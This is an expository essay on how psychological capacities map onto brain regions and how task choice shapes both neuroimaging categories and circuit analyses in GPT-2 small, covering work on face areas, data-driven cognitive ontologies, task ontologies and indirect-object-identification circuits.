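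### Faces or expertise?

The face area that Kanwisher and colleagues described in 1997 also lies in the fusiform gyrus, and the dispute about its label has led to some unusually direct experiments. Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed that people use the area to tell apart members of any category they have enough practice with. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so comparing responses to faces and ordinary objects cannot show whether the area is specialized for faces or for expertise. Separating the two explanations requires testing people who are experts on something else.

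Gauthier's group trained volunteers to recognise "greebles", a family of invented objects, and reported in 1999 that the face area responded more to greebles as people learned them. In 2000, they reported that the area also responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Critics answered that the response to faces was still much larger, that greebles look a bit like faces, and that experts may pay more attention to things that interest them. Harel and colleagues (2010) supported the attention explanation. They found that the extra activity in car experts spread far beyond the face area and shrank when cars were irrelevant to the task. But McGugin and colleagues (2012) scanned at a higher resolution and still found an effect of car expertise in strongly face-selective cortex.

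Evidence from patients favours the narrower label, "faces", over "expertise". Duchaine and colleagues (2004) tested a man with severe, lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, and he learned to recognise greebles as well as other people did. If one mechanism for expertise served both categories, he should have struggled with both. When Parvizi and colleagues (2012) electrically stimulated face-selective sites in a patient's fusiform gyrus, the faces in front of him looked distorted, while other objects looked much the same.

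Experience still matters, since monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised without letting them see faces did not develop the usual face-selective areas. Most plausibly, experience with faces helps build a mechanism that then matters mostly for faces. The car results do not rule out that the region might also contribute to other kinds of expertise, so "for faces" may correctly describe its main function but not everything it does.

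### Counting the jobs of a region

Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that brain regions normally have several functions. He counted how many of eleven task domains, such as language, vision, memory and action, activated each region across 1,469 imaging experiments. A typical large region was active in about nine domains. Dividing the cortex into nearly a thousand small pieces reduced the figure to about four, so the size of the regions explains some of the overlap but not all of it. In Anderson's theory of neural reuse, existing circuits acquire new functions, both in evolution and during a person's life, and contribute to different capacities by combining with different circuits.

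A simple count can exaggerate the overlap because it gives a region's occasional and regular contributions the same weight. The count also depends on how the domains are divided. For example, reading a list of words in order to remember them is both a language task and a memory task.

A statistical model can also estimate overlap without researchers deciding in advance which capacity each task engages. FreeSurfer's *Nested Cognitive Ontology Estimated From 10,449 Experiments* summarises work that applied such a model to BrainMap data from 83 tasks. The model assumes that each task draws on several "components" and that these components activate overlapping regions. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes ranged from highly specialised, serving few components, to highly flexible. An average number of functions per region therefore hides large differences between regions.

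### Can brain maps tell the terms of cognitive control apart?

Cognitive control is an umbrella term for the processes that keep thought and action directed at a goal. In 2010, Lenartowicz, Kalar, Congdon and Poldrack tested whether four of its supposed components have distinguishable patterns of brain activity. The components were response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching, which often appear alongside "cognitive control" in published papers. The researchers collected activation patterns from BrainMap studies of each component and tested whether they could predict the component's label from the pattern. Figdor (2011) describes and criticises the study in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*.

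Response selection was clearly easier to distinguish than the other labels. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that it probably exists as a process, while some of the others might be "manifest only in the minds of cognitive scientists".

Figdor thinks this goes too far. The analysis tried to predict a word that researchers had attached to their studies. If they use "task switching" for varied tasks, the brain maps will vary too, and the prediction will fail even if people have a capacity for switching between tasks. She thinks a failure probably means that researchers have operationalized the term badly. Even the successful prediction needs checking, because the sample might have been too small or the tasks given that label might just have been unusually similar.

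The "response selection" category included the Simon task, which many researchers treat as a test of response inhibition, like the stop-signal task. If the Simon studies had been classified under "response inhibition" instead, both sets of maps would have changed, and the conclusion about which process exists might have changed too.

*Defining an Ontology of Cognitive Control Requires Attention to Component Interactions*, a commentary by David Badre, points out that components such as working memory and the gating process that controls what enters it work closely together. If most tasks engage both, their brain maps will look alike even though the two processes do different things.

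### Predicting the contents of a new study

A stronger test is to predict something about people or experiments that weren't used to build the map. Poldrack and Yarkoni report that a program trained on some people's scans was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of eight tasks other people were doing, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A later program had to choose among 26 contrasts and was right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. When it was wrong, it often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the quirks of each experiment.

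However, recognising a task is easier than recognising a capacity. A program could identify a reading task from the flicker of the screen, without detecting anything specific to reading. In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues made the problem harder by predicting terms that several studies shared. They pooled 30 studies with 837 participants and 196 experimental conditions, and described each condition with terms such as "faces", "places", "words", "left hand", "calculation" and "language".

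The method requires a region to pass tests of both forward and reverse inference. The forward test compares each term with its alternatives, so the "places" map shows where activity is higher for places than for the average of faces, objects and scrambled pictures. Some of the response to pictures in general remains, because the pictures also differ between studies in other ways, such as whether they have a background.

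For the reverse inference, Varoquaux and colleagues trained a program to predict which terms applied, given the whole pattern of brain activity. The program first learned narrow distinctions, such as faces versus places, then combined them to decide whether each term applied. A program like this can use voxels that have nothing to do with the term. For example, if people press a button whenever they see a picture, it may use activity in motor cortex to cancel out the effect of the button press. The researchers therefore kept only the voxels that also passed the forward test.

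They trained the program on 27 studies, tested it on the remaining three, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. They scored each term by the chance that the program ranked a randomly chosen map with the term above a randomly chosen map without it (the area under the ROC curve), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program did well on nearly every term and beat standard methods, including Neurosynth. The final maps recovered the face area, a nearby area for places, an area for written words, and a language network mainly in the left hemisphere. A category could still fail the test. The program did poorly on "digits", and the map for that term showed no meaningful regions.

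This is good evidence that some labels carry over from one laboratory's experiments to another's. But most of the terms describe what people saw, heard or did, which a second researcher could check without any theory of the mind. The term "faces" means that there were faces on the screen. Researchers cannot use it to distinguish face perception from visual expertise, because the database had no label for expertise. The map for "calculation" included a part of the cerebellum that other researchers connect with working memory, but the program could not make that connection because working memory was not on the list of terms either.

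Psychological labels of that kind were too rare in the data to test properly. Varoquaux and colleagues add that deciding whether a task involves working memory is "challenging and often contentious", whereas anyone can record which hand a person used. The method therefore had its clearest success with labels that the circularity hardly affects, and it has not yet been properly tested on labels that do have this problem.

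Some other psychological categories have passed a similar test. NeuWrite West's *Resolving conflict in the medial frontal cortex* describes work by Kragel and colleagues, who looked for patterns shared by different studies of the same domain. They found a pattern in the middle cingulate cortex that was common to studies of pain and absent from the other domains they examined. They also found one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that was specific to negative emotion.

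### The language network

The language network that Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have studied is probably the strongest case for a close match between a capacity and a part of the brain. They find the network in each person with the EvLab localizer, which compares brain responses to sentences and nonwords, and then measure its activity during tasks that might use the same mechanisms as language. In 2011, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher tested arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, and most of the language regions responded weakly or not at all.

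In 2012, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher showed that Broca's area contains a patch that responds selectively to language, right beside one that responds to many kinds of demanding task. This is compatible with Poldrack's weak figures for Broca's area because the border between the patches falls in a different place in each brain. A cube at fixed coordinates will include some of both, and so will a database that pools coordinates from thousands of people. Some of the overlap in the large surveys must come from this blurring.

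Research on patients provides independent support. Rosemary Varley and others have studied people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, who can still do arithmetic or work out what another person believes, so these abilities evidently do not need an intact language network.

The label "language network" rests on more than the localizer contrast, because researchers also tested several other processes that could have activated the same voxels. Even so, the network matches only a broad category. Fedorenko's group has looked for parts of it that handle grammar but not the meanings of words, and has found that regions sensitive to one are also sensitive to the other.

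The boundary between language and memory is also less clear. Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, discuss an analysis of Neurosynth data in which the overall maps for language and memory had a correlation of 0.37, so one map accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. They also describe three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus on both sides, who named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did, although standard tests had found no language problems. Conversely, people with a progressive language disorder do worse than healthy people on memory tests, including tests that use pictures instead of words.

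These findings suggest that finding a word and recalling an event are related, but the two may not share a mechanism. One might depend on the other, or the damage might have affected more than one system. Piai and colleagues note that some researchers require similar electrical activity in the shared area, not just overlap in location. The choice between these standards depends partly on what one means by "the same capacity".

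### What many-to-many mapping implies

Most of this evidence suggests a many-to-many mapping, in which one region contributes to several capacities and one capacity draws on several regions. Where that holds, no single psychological label describes what a region does, and activity there is weak evidence for any one capacity. Claims that a region or network is "for" one capacity work best in a few cases, such as faces and language, and even those claims need some qualification.

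Psychological capacities can share brain regions and still be real. A set of regions working together might be specific to one capacity even if each region also contributes to others, just as English words are distinct even though they share letters. Poldrack and Yarkoni consider it very unlikely that any single region or network corresponds neatly to working memory, much as nobody expects to find a single gene for it. They do not think this alone is a reason to abandon the concept.

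Different brains can also do the same thing in different ways. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, cite studies of working memory in which people used different strategies for the same task and so activated different regions. They also imagine an animal that always lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either on or off, which allows 2⁶⁰ possible states, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. If the colour is encoded in the combination of all 60, and the combination changes each time, researchers could record for years and never find a pattern, even though the animal can tell red from green.

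A poor match does count against the stronger claim that everyone has the same single, dedicated mechanism for a capacity. Researchers can often start with behaviour to show that a category itself is badly drawn. Ozkirli and colleagues give the example of visual illusions, which psychologists group into illusions of size, contrast, orientation and texture. A person's susceptibility to one illusion does not reliably predict their susceptibility to another, even within the same group, so there is probably no general susceptibility to illusions for a brain region to explain. Some researchers reported that people with a smaller primary visual cortex see stronger size illusions, but a later study failed to replicate the result.

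## Can the categories be corrected from brain data, or from a better account of tasks?

If brain regions match psychological capacities only loosely, the problem may be the list of capacities. Much of that list dates back at least to 1890, when William James wrote about attention, perception, memory, imagination, reasoning and emotion. Psychologists still organise their research around most of these words, which the neuroscientist György Buzsáki calls "dreamed-up vocabulary".

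A cognitive ontology is a list of the capacities that a science takes to exist and the relations between them. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu divide proposals for a better ontology into radical and incremental approaches. Researchers who take the radical approach discard the old list and build a new one, usually from brain data. They then have to show that the new categories are categories of cognition at all. Those who take the incremental approach test the old list entry by entry and revise the entries that fail, but they risk inheriting the list's mistakes.

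### Starting from the brain

In 2021, Elizabeth Beam and her colleagues published one of the most thorough radical attempts to correct the categories. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Beam wondered whether categories drawn from the data would fit brain scans better than the existing ones.

The team collected 18,155 imaging articles. For each one, they recorded which of 114 brain structures it reported activity in and which of 1,683 psychological terms it contained. The terms included "emotional memory", "retrieval" and "face identification task". They set aside 30% of the articles for later checks. In the rest, they counted how often each term and each structure occurred in the same article.

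Raw counts favour common words and large structures, so the researchers compared each count with what chance would produce, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(term and structure) / (P(term) × P(structure))]

Suppose 10% of articles mention fear and 20% report activity in the amygdala. If the two were unrelated, 2% of articles would have both, and the PMI would be zero. If 6% have both, the ratio of the actual to the expected share is 3, and the PMI is about 1.1.

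Each structure now had a profile of 1,683 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted structures with similar profiles into groups. The researchers gave each group the 5 to 25 terms that best predicted activity in it and were best predicted by that activity. They had to set the number of groups in advance, so they tried every number from 2 to 25 and kept the one that gave the best predictions on articles set aside for tuning.

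The best number of domains was six. The researchers named each domain after the term with the most connections to the others in its list. The resulting names were memory, reward, vision, language, manipulation and reaction time. Some domains combine terms from categories that are usually kept separate. The memory domain, for example, includes terms for both memory and emotion.

Beam and her colleagues compared their six domains with two frameworks that experts had written. One was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a scheme for psychiatric research that sorts mental functions into broad systems. The other was the DSM, the manual that psychiatrists use for diagnosis. They turned both into lists of search terms and ran three tests:

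- Could a classifier predict, from the brain structures in an article it had not seen, which domains' terms the text would contain? The new domains did better than either rival, and the DSM's category for psychotic illness did no better than chance.
- Did articles that belonged to the same domain resemble each other more than articles from different domains? The new domains won again, and the DSM unexpectedly beat RDoC.
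- Did each domain's typical pattern match the individual articles assigned to it? The new domains and RDoC both did better than the DSM.

These results suggest that the experts' lists could be improved. But the first test favours the new domains, because the researchers had chosen the number of domains and their terms by how well they predicted articles from the same literature, and nobody had tuned RDoC or the DSM in this way.

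Genon and colleagues proposed in 2018 to study one brain region at a time. De Brigard and Gessell describe the method in four steps in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*. A researcher chooses a region, gathers every study in the databases that reports peak activity there, and works out which tasks and capacities are associated with the region more often than its general level of activity would predict. The researcher then infers a single operation that could explain them all. For the anterior insula, which researchers have linked with everything from pain to working memory, Genon and colleagues suggested "task engagement maintenance". The method is appealing because it surveys the whole literature, so the result does not depend on which capacity one laboratory was looking for.

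De Brigard and Gessell doubt that the first step is as neutral as it sounds, because experts disagree about where regions begin and end. When Tremblay and Dick asked 159 specialists in the neurobiology of language to locate Broca's area, only half chose the standard pair of neighbouring patches. The anterior insula may also be more than one region, since an anatomist who examined its tissue in 1940 found at least eight distinct areas.

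The last step is harder still, because the list of possible operations can grow as studies accumulate. Forty years ago there were a couple of computational models of what the hippocampus does. Now there are enough to fill whole volumes, because modellers usually fit each model to data from one kind of task. A model from 2017 did bring together work on navigation and work on learning from rewards, but De Brigard and Gessell regard such successes as exceptions, and they did not come from a straightforward inference from the pooled data. A label abstract enough to cover every task is compatible with almost any theory. The philosopher Colin Klein has pointed out this weakness in "sensorimotor integration", Price and Friston's label for the word area. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a finding about the anterior insula that would conflict with the label "task engagement maintenance".

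Buzsáki would start with patterns of brain activity and ask what each one does. This is possible up to a point. Researchers can map networks without a task, by finding voxels whose activity rises and falls together while people rest in the scanner. But to find out what a network contributes to behaviour, they have to choose tasks and describe the results, though they need not use James's words to do so.

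### What the data bring with them

Projects that pool imaging results start from the capacities that researchers believed they were studying. Burnston argues in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* that these projects therefore take the existing categories as given and offer no specific way to amend them. "Reaction time", one of Beam's six domains, illustrates the problem. Experimenters measure it in nearly every kind of study, and nobody would call it a mental capacity. The algorithm found a real regularity in the articles, but that regularity partly reflects how psychologists run and report experiments.

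Collecting more articles does not remove this kind of error, which De Brigard and Gessell describe as "just the wrong signal" rather than noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of studies. But if 30% of studies labelled "working memory" use a task that measures something else, and laboratories keep choosing tasks the same way, the figure will still be about 30% after ten thousand more studies.

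Replacing the articles' words with brain maps only partly helps. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues tested RDoC with 84 whole-brain activation maps from 6,192 people. They developed their models using 37 maps selected to represent RDoC's domains evenly, so the categories under test also helped determine which tasks went into the sample.

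Pooled data can contradict the categories that went into them, so Burnston's objection goes too far if it denies this. Psychologists had separate words for memory and emotion, but Beam's algorithm grouped them together. The algorithm cannot show why they go together, though. Memory and emotion might share a mechanism, or experimenters might often use emotional pictures in memory studies, in which case the scans would reflect both processes whether or not they were related. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to run an experiment that varies memory or emotion while holding the other constant.

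In 2016, Joseph McCaffrey and Edouard Machery raised the "reification objection" that researchers who build categories in this way mistake a mathematical summary for a psychological entity. A clustering algorithm set to make six groups will make six, whatever the data look like. Beam and her colleagues partly answer this objection by choosing the number of groups according to how well they predict. That makes the groups useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that people have six corresponding abilities.

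Krickel has argued that even if neuroscientists skipped the statistics and identified the mechanisms themselves, they would not get a meaningful list of capacities. She calls this the triviality problem. For example, we could invent a capacity called "blunching", defined as either recalling a telephone number or catching a ball. Something in the brain produces every instance of blunching, so if having a mechanism were enough to be on the list, blunching would qualify. Researchers cannot exclude it just by saying that it has two mechanisms rather than one, because the abstraction problem means they cannot count mechanisms without some view of what the mechanisms are for.

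Krickel still considers brain data useful, because she treats mechanisms as indirect evidence about which set of categories best organises the findings. If two behaviours depend on similar mechanisms, researchers have reason to expect them to change together, and so to try classing them together.

Krickel has also suggested, with Goddu, a standard from biology. Biologists class a bat's wing with a human arm, despite their different uses, because the two are homologous, which roughly means they share an underlying structure and ancestry. On one recent account, homologous parts count as the same because they share a developmental mechanism, which determines what kind of part grows rather than how it looks. In insects, for example, switching off the gene Ultrabithorax makes a forewing grow in place of a hindwing. Krickel and Goddu propose to treat two cognitive capacities as one if the same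 kind of developmental mechanism produces both. This would give researchers evidence that does not come from a scanning task. They offer the proposal as a proof of concept, and nobody has yet used it to revise the list of capacities.

### Starting from tasks

In 2011, Carrie Figdor drew a different lesson from the failure to distinguish the terms of cognitive control. She argued that a useful cognitive ontology depends on a useful task ontology, a systematic classification of what experimenters have people do. Researchers may disagree about what working memory is, but they can look up which pictures appeared on the screen and what the instructions were.

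van Stee (2025), in *Apples and oranges*, shows how to do this with brain-imaging studies of self-reflection. She lists the stimuli in each study and how long they appeared, the instructions, the required response, the time allowed, and the control condition. She also records anything else that affects what the study measured, such as questionnaires after the scan. The studies turn out to use two main types of task:

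| | Judging adjectives | Reflecting freely |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Words such as "ambitious" or "careless" | None |
| Instruction | Judge whether the word describes you | Think about who you are as a person |
| Time allowed | Usually 2 to 4 seconds | Up to 120 seconds |
| Typical control | Judge whether the word describes someone else, or count its syllables | Think about someone else, such as the queen |
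| Label van Stee proposes | Accessing a personality schema | Self-reflection on personality |

After the free task, one participant reported being extroverted and talkative but having sides that only friends know. Nobody can arrive at such a thought in two seconds when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Van Stee argues that people who quickly judge adjectives retrieve a rough, existing picture of themselves, whereas people who reflect freely can revise it.

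The adjective task has an odd design because psychologists invented it to show that people remember words better after relating them to themselves. That is why the words appear so briefly and why early studies used syllable counting as a control. Subtracting syllable counting leaves whatever is involved in thinking about any person, so it cannot isolate thinking about oneself. The adjectives come from a list that two psychologists compiled from a 1925 dictionary. Another psychologist later removed words for physical characteristics, such as "strong", but kept "strong-minded". Anyone who uses the list has therefore accepted, probably without knowing it, that personality belongs to the mind and not the body.

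The same inventory can also merge categories. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Some studies treat the task as a test of working memory and others as a test of task switching. Van Stee would group these studies together where the experimental contrast is identical, whereas a database that searches by label separates them.

These mistakes affect clinical research. Researchers have used the adjective task to study patients with schizophrenia, who are thought to have trouble with self-reflection. If van Stee is right, the researchers have been comparing how patients and healthy people retrieve a ready-made self-description, and have learned little about self-reflection in these patients.

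Even a complete description of a task does not determine which capacity the task engages. Van Stee accepts this, and says that the right label is a matter of "analysis and argument" rather than a discoverable fact. The description also does not determine which details matter. If one laboratory shows adjectives for 2 seconds and another shows the same adjectives for 3, their task descriptions differ, and dismissing that difference requires a view about self-reflection.

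In *How to build a cognitive ontology*, Francken (2025) tries to make such judgements explicit. In her method, a researcher collects all the tasks that published studies have used for a capacity and groups them separately by their history, by the brain activity they produce, and by how similar experts think they are. The researcher then weighs these groupings against each other, combines them into one, and tests the result in the setting where people will use it. Psychological labels are added only after this test.

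In her hypothetical example, five tests of working memory fall into two groups. The group she labels "working memory maintenance" contains forward digit span, in which people repeat a string of digits, and delayed match to sample, in which they decide whether an item is the one they saw before. The other group, "working memory manipulation", contains card sorting; backward digit span, in which people repeat the digits in reverse; and the n-back task, in which they respond when an item in a sequence matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

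The weighing step can decide the outcome. Suppose that card sorting and the n-back task have a similarity of 0.2 by history, 0.8 by brain activity and 0.6 by expert opinion, and that the researcher groups tasks whose average is above 0.5. With equal weights, the average is

(0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.53

so the tasks belong together. If history counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it is

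(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.45

and they do not. Francken replies that the weights should depend on the purpose, and that a clinician who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease may need different groups from a researcher who studies healthy memory. That is reasonable as long as the groups can then fail a test. If people whose performance on backward digit span declines show no decline on the n-back task, for instance, a clinician has a reason to separate them. Francken leaves both the statistics of weighing and the method of testing to future research, so for now her proposal is a plan rather than a result.

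### Does a region need a single function?

Genon and colleagues assumed that a single operation underlies everything a region does. Burnston calls this assumption "computational absolutism" and argues for contextualism, the view that a region's function can change with the circumstances. A well-known example is MT, a visual area that neuroscientists long described as the motion area, although its neurons also carry information about depth. Genon and colleagues would look for one operation that covers both, whereas a contextualist would accept that MT contributes to seeing motion in some conditions and depth in others.

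Contextualism fits the evidence that brain regions take part in many capacities, and it avoids uninformative labels. But a contextualist could explain away any surprising result by proposing a new context. To prevent that, researchers have to specify the contexts before they collect the data and show that a region's contribution stays the same within each. They therefore need a good classification of tasks, and Burnston reaches the same conclusion.

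Burnston goes further than most contextualists need to. On the usual view, a person remembers a list because the task engages a capacity called memory, which some brain activity embodies. Burnston thinks that the activity explains the behaviour directly and that there need not be any fact about which capacity was at work. He treats words like "memory" as heuristics that help researchers notice which differences between tasks might affect the brain. This would resolve much of the dispute about what tasks measure, but it makes it harder to explain why a laboratory memory test should help a doctor predict whether a patient will remember to turn off the stove. Burnston would need to find a similarity in what the two situations require of the brain, and psychologists hoped the word "memory" would help them find such similarities.

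Pluralism about classification holds that several lists of capacities can be legitimate at once, each for its own purposes. Francken and colleagues accept a limited version in which every category has to respect real causal differences. They cite the philosopher Richard Boyd's rule that a category should be split whenever the difference improves prediction. Separating categories whose members behave alike and work the same way complicates the list without improving prediction.

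Muhammad Ali Khalidi has argued that psychological and neural classifications can cut across each other, so a capacity such as episodic memory may be a legitimate category even if no category of brain mechanism matches it. He is still a realist about capacities. Such realists believe that when different tasks give converging results, some underlying causal structure is responsible, and that a good list of capacities should capture that structure. They might object that if purposes decide the categories, no list can be wrong.

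Francken raises three objections to realism. Realists make a strong assumption about how mind and brain are related, they would have trouble finding the underlying structure because mechanisms are hard to demarcate, and their belief in one right set of criteria conflicts with pluralism. The second objection is the most persuasive, though it shows only that the structure is hard to identify, not that it doesn't exist. The third assumes pluralism, the view it is meant to defend. In practice the two sides may differ less than this suggests, since a pluralist who tests each list of categories against new predictions also uses evidence to rule some of them out.

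### How physicists learned to measure temperature

Researchers who revise tasks, capacities and mechanisms together still have no independent standard to check them against. Francken and colleagues reply that physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature, and cite Hasok Chang's history, *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People could at first judge heat only by how things felt. Around the start of the seventeenth century, investigators built thermoscopes, tubes in which air or liquid expanded when warmed. These had no numbers, so they showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People had reason to trust them because the readings mostly agreed with their senses. Once they trusted the instrument, they could use it to correct their senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the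 first hand and warm to the second, even though a thermoscope gives the same reading anywhere in the bowl.

To put numbers on the tube, thermometer makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Thermoscopes helped them find candidates, and they settled on the freezing and boiling of water. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary with the vessel and with how much air the water contains, so in the eighteenth century experimenters learned to place the thermometer in the steam instead.

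They could now mark 0 and 100 and divide the space between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at the two marks but disagree in between, so the two liquids cannot both expand evenly. To find out which one is right, an experimenter would have to compare them with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer already known to be accurate. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a task measures a capacity that they can observe only through tasks.

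In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without solving the problem, by requiring that thermometers of the same type at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities. He could therefore prefer air thermometers without assuming any theory of what heat is.

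William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it no longer depended on any particular substance. Physicists used their existing thermometers to measure how far real gases departed from an ideal gas, and used the results to correct gas thermometer readings.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, investigators relied on a standard they could not fully justify, used it to build a better one, and used the better one to correct the first.

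### When is the circle vicious?

For Francken and colleagues, the circle is vicious if identifying a mechanism requires the same assumptions about tasks that the mechanism was meant to test, because the researcher then learns nothing. If the assumptions concern different tasks, a second round of research can correct the first.

Their example is the dispute about whether the brain damps down or strengthens the expected part of a visual signal. Work that compared random lines with shapes made from similar lines suggested damping, while work with illusory contours, edges that people see although nothing is drawn there, suggested strengthening. Comparing these two studies again would not have settled the dispute. In 2012, Kok and colleagues designed a third task in which people learned that certain sounds went with certain striped patterns, which let the experimenters control what people expected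 to see. The results favoured strengthening, at least for now.

A new task is necessary for progress, but it isn't enough. A laboratory that doubts the stop-signal task may learn nothing by replacing it with another that relies on the same idea of response inhibition. The third task on expectations was useful because it let the experimenters control something that the earlier tasks had left open, and because the two proposals predicted different results.

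Psychologists are also in a worse position than Regnault. His thermometers mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter, and he was dealing with small discrepancies. Tests of working memory can disagree much more. De Brigard and Gessell cite a 2009 study in which people's scores on the n-back task had no correlation with their scores on backward digit span, although psychologists widely use both as measures of working memory. (Francken's hypothetical analysis put these two in the same group.)

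Psychologists can learn from disagreement, though, as Regnault did. Later work on the n-back task suggests that it involves two processes, holding items in mind and updating them. A neural network model built to imitate human performance on the task needed long-term memory as well as working memory. Each finding gives researchers a reason to change either the task or the label.

Much of this correction comes from studying behaviour. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues argued in "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" that neuroscientists should analyse behaviour carefully in its own right instead of expecting brain data to explain it. Krakauer later helped to criticise a standard test of motor learning, in which lights come on in a repeating order and people press the matching buttons. People get faster with practice, and behavioural evidence alone suggests that most of the gain comes from those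 who realise what the order is. The task therefore mainly measures explicit learning of a sequence, although researchers had taken the gain as a sign that people's movements were improving without their noticing.

An older case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans began to fail. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Examining his brain would have revealed a mechanism, but Pfungst had to change the task to learn what it was for.

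Francken and colleagues judge progress by whether tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together better after each round, and whether the result predicts more and helps to treat patients. They admit that this process could get stuck. Scientists who make only small improvements may settle on categories that fit together well even though a much better set exists. Any small change would then make the fit worse, and only a much larger change in the categories and methods would get them to the better set.

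## How does the choice of task shape the circuits found in language models?

Researchers who study language models have to start from a task, even though they can switch off any component and run the same sentence again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a person. To find a circuit, a researcher chooses a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it and contrasting prompts that do not, and decides how to score the output. The researcher then intervenes on the model's components and keeps the ones that change the score. Each of these steps depends on what the researcher takes the task to be.

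### Finding a circuit step by step

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

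They chose this behaviour partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, also gives practical reasons for the choice. The right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way. These are good reasons to start with such a task, but as a result the best-understood circuits tend to be for behaviours with short answers and solutions that people can write down in advance. A model may not use the solution people have in mind. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, using a method involving Fourier transforms that researchers understood only afterwards.

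Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For the contrast prompts, they used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so there is no single right answer. These prompts serve the same purpose as a control condition in a brain scan. Both kinds of prompt need a name next, so comparing them cancels whatever makes the model produce a name and leaves whatever determines which name it produces.

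The researchers scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many sentences. A logit is the number that a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small scored 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). But the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference does not depend on those words. A component that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on the score, even if the model needs that component to write a name at all.

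The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an original sentence but replaced one head's activity with its activity on the matching contrast sentence, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the output. If the score fell a lot, the head had been sending useful information by that route. They began with heads that affect the output directly, then worked backwards through the model, looking for heads that affect the ones already found.

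They ended up with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven types by where each head attends and what it contributes:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with help from the previous token heads |
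| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output if researchers disable the name movers |

To test the circuit, they disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's activity with its average on the contrast prompts. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Researchers call this kind of measure the circuit's faithfulness.

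A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore ran a harder test, disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and comparing the two scores. For some sets of heads, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the original score of 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

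The circuit also has less to do with indirect objects than the name of the task suggests. Its heads detect a repeated name and avoid it, which requires no grammar. Wang and colleagues used this to mislead the model with passages that repeat the right answer. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives some milk to someone whose name the model must supply. Mary is still the indirect object, but on passages like this the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. In the original templates, "the indirect object" and "the name that appears once" always pick out the same word, so the model's answers to them could not show which description was right. The interventions suggested that the second description was closer, and the new prompts supported it.

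### One head under two names

Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) was one of the two negative name movers. On Wang and colleagues' task, it works against the right answer by attending to a name and making that name less likely. They guessed that it helps the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

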